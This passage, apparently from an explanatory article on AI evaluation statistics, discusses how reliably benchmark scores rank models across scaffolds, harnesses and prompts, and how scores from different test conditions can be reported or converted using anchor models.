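*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The data cover 54 models (counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model), 13 scaffolds and nearly 30,000 task attempts.

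They used the same data to calculate reliability for two different claims. For a claim about a complete system, meaning one model in one scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 on every benchmark. For a claim about the model in general, whatever the scaffold, it was between 0.148 and 0.841. A model that happens to suit its scaffold does make a better system, but that advantage counts as error when someone wants to know which model is better overall.

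Changing the scaffold is more likely to change the conclusions when the model-by-scaffold variance is large relative to the model variance. Hardy and colleagues measure this with *inter-scaffold reliability*, which is high if two scaffolds rank the same models similarly on the same tasks. It was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. Someone who switches scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web should therefore expect a quite different ranking. Scaffolds also seem to affect which tasks get solved, even where neither scaffold is better overall. The researchers estimate an 84% probability that which tasks get solved depends more on the scaffold than on the model.

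Adding tasks helps only with errors that come from the choice of tasks. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the formula above approaches

V_M / (V_M + V_MC/c),

and no number of tasks can exceed this ceiling. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks and a reliability of 0.148 for ranking models, and infinitely many similar tasks would raise that only to 0.153. The remaining error from scaffolds is about five and a half times the variance between the models. Across all nine benchmarks, unlimited tasks would add at most 0.097. Only CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode, a test of scientific programming, could exceed 0.75 in this way.

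Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks works better for ranking models on agent tasks in general. The projected reliability rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost roughly $8,100, while the full set costs more than $47,000.

The estimates for single benchmarks are rough, because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds and many models ran in only one of them. USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, has 13 models and 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. Online-Mind2Web has ten models that ran in both, but its 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability still runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The general point about tasks follows from the formula and doesn't depend on these figures. Hardy and colleagues also found that actual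 scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, which matters to anyone who checks scores against a threshold.

### A share of 0.5% and a range of 47 points

Gringras made a similar analysis of his six models, four configurations (direct questions and three scaffolds) and four safety benchmarks. He first divided up the variance of the individual answers, each of which counts as safe or not:

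| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 77.6% |

The benchmark's share is 33 times the scaffold's mostly because some benchmarks are harder than others. The ratio is therefore little help in judging whether scores stay equivalent when the scaffold changes.

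Effects can also be large when their share of the variance is only 0.5%, partly because single right-or-wrong results vary so much. If a model gives safe answers 75% of the time when asked directly and 65% of the time in a scaffold, the variance between the two conditions is 0.05², or 0.0025, and the total variance of the answers is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. A fall of 10 percentage points therefore accounts for only 1.2% of the variance.

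Averaging further shrinks the share of variance attributed to scaffolds, because two of the three scaffolds barely changed the pooled score and opposite effects on different models count as interactions. Scaffolds explain only 0.1% of the variance in Llama 4's answers, yet its score on one benchmark varied by 19.0 points between configurations. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA varied by 47.5 points. Gemini's scores varied by an average of 6.1 points per benchmark, compared with 27.7 for DeepSeek, so a developer can learn little about her own model from a scaffold's average effect.

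Gringras then estimated how reliably a single safety score, averaged over benchmarks and configurations, would rank the models. For the five models with complete data, the reliability was 0.251 (95% interval 0 to 0.879). The estimate is low mainly because the models ranked differently on different benchmarks. Doubling the configurations to eight and tripling the benchmarks to 12 would raise the reliability to a projected 0.51.

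The interval is so wide because it comes from resampling only five models. The estimate was 0.58 without the sycophancy items and 0.37 with a method that could include Gemini, with similarly wide intervals. The data therefore show neither that an overall score is reliable nor that it is useless. Gringras reasonably concludes that nobody should approve or reject a model based on such a score.

### Reporting scores that are not equivalent

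When equivalence fails, it is most informative to report each condition. Gringras proposes a table for each model, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each configuration, and deliberately leaves out an overall score. He would also list how many questions it takes, on average, for a scaffold to cause one more unsafe answer. This number is easy to understand when the effect is clear, but it works badly when the true difference may be zero, because it then has no upper limit.

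Such a table would be unreadable with 100 prompts, so a range is more practical. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95th percentile as the score an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what a user without that skill might get. This only holds if the tested prompts resemble the ones these people would write. Percentiles are better than the best and worst scores, which move further apart as an evaluator tries more prompts. Two models' ranges can overlap even when one model does better on every prompt. If one scores between 70% and 80% and the other between 67% and 77%, the first may be 3 points ahead on each prompt.

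Restricting the claim to one condition takes less work, for example by saying that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. That is enough for someone who will use the model in the same set-up, but the score can't be compared with scores from other set-ups. The evaluator also shouldn't choose the condition just because it gave the best score. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) finds that the top-ranked prompt often changes when the evaluation is repeated under different conditions, particularly on a small budget.

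### Converting scores between conditions

Testing organisations often convert scores from one version of an exam to the scale of another, a process called *linking*. The two versions must have something in common, such as people who take both or items that appear in both. For AI systems, an evaluator can run a few *anchor models* under both conditions. Hardy and colleagues give similar advice for leaderboards with many missing combinations, where shared models and scaffolds have to connect the benchmarks.

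Here are invented scores for four anchor models:

| Model | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 44% |
| Q | 60% | 56% |
| R | 70% | 68% |
| S | 80% | 80% |
| Average | 65% | 62% |

The simplest conversion adds the average difference of 3 points to every new score. But the new harness also spreads the models further apart, so a better conversion adjusts for the spread as well:

converted score = old average + (old standard deviation/new standard deviation) × (new score − new average).

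The ratio of the standard deviations is 0.83. A fifth model that scores 74% in the new harness gets 65 + 0.83 × (74 − 62), or 75%, on the old scale. Adding 3 points would have given 77%. In this example the formula reproduces the old scores of all four anchor models exactly, because the new harness changes all their scores by the same rule.

The conversion breaks down when the shift differs between models. On Gringras's sycophancy items, the five models scored on average 0.5 points higher with map-reduce than with direct questions. Subtracting this average from each map-reduce score gives:

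| Model | Map-reduce | Converted | Actual direct score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.2% | 31.7% | 49.0% | −17.3 pp |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.8% | 45.3% | 42.5% | +2.8 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.4% | 29.9% | 34.6% | −4.7 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | 33.4% | 32.9% | 32.2% | +0.7 pp |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.8% | 29.3% | 11.0% | +18.3 pp |

The errors average zero, but the converted scores for Opus and Llama are each off by more than 17 points. Adjusting for the spread makes the conversion worse, with errors of 20 points for Opus and more than 16 for GPT-5.2. No other formula based on the total score would do much better, because it would have to turn two nearly equal scores into 49% and 11%. This is why the APA put rank order first in its guidelines.

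More anchor models would give a more precise estimate of the average shift, but they would not solve the problem, because the individual shifts in this example have a standard deviation of about 13 points. A converted score for a new model would typically be off by at least that much. The reworded maths problems that Faghih and colleagues tested are much better suited to conversion, because nearly all their models' shifts should lie within 2 points of the average.

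An evaluator can test a conversion by leaving out one anchor model at a time, deriving the formula from the others, and comparing the omitted model's converted score with its actual score. If the errors are larger than her equivalence margin, she should report the conditions separately. She also needs to repeat the check for new models, which may respond to the change differently from the anchors. A conversion may also fail for the same model at different settings. For example, GPT-6 Astra's gain from the Provider Adapter on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its reasoning effort.
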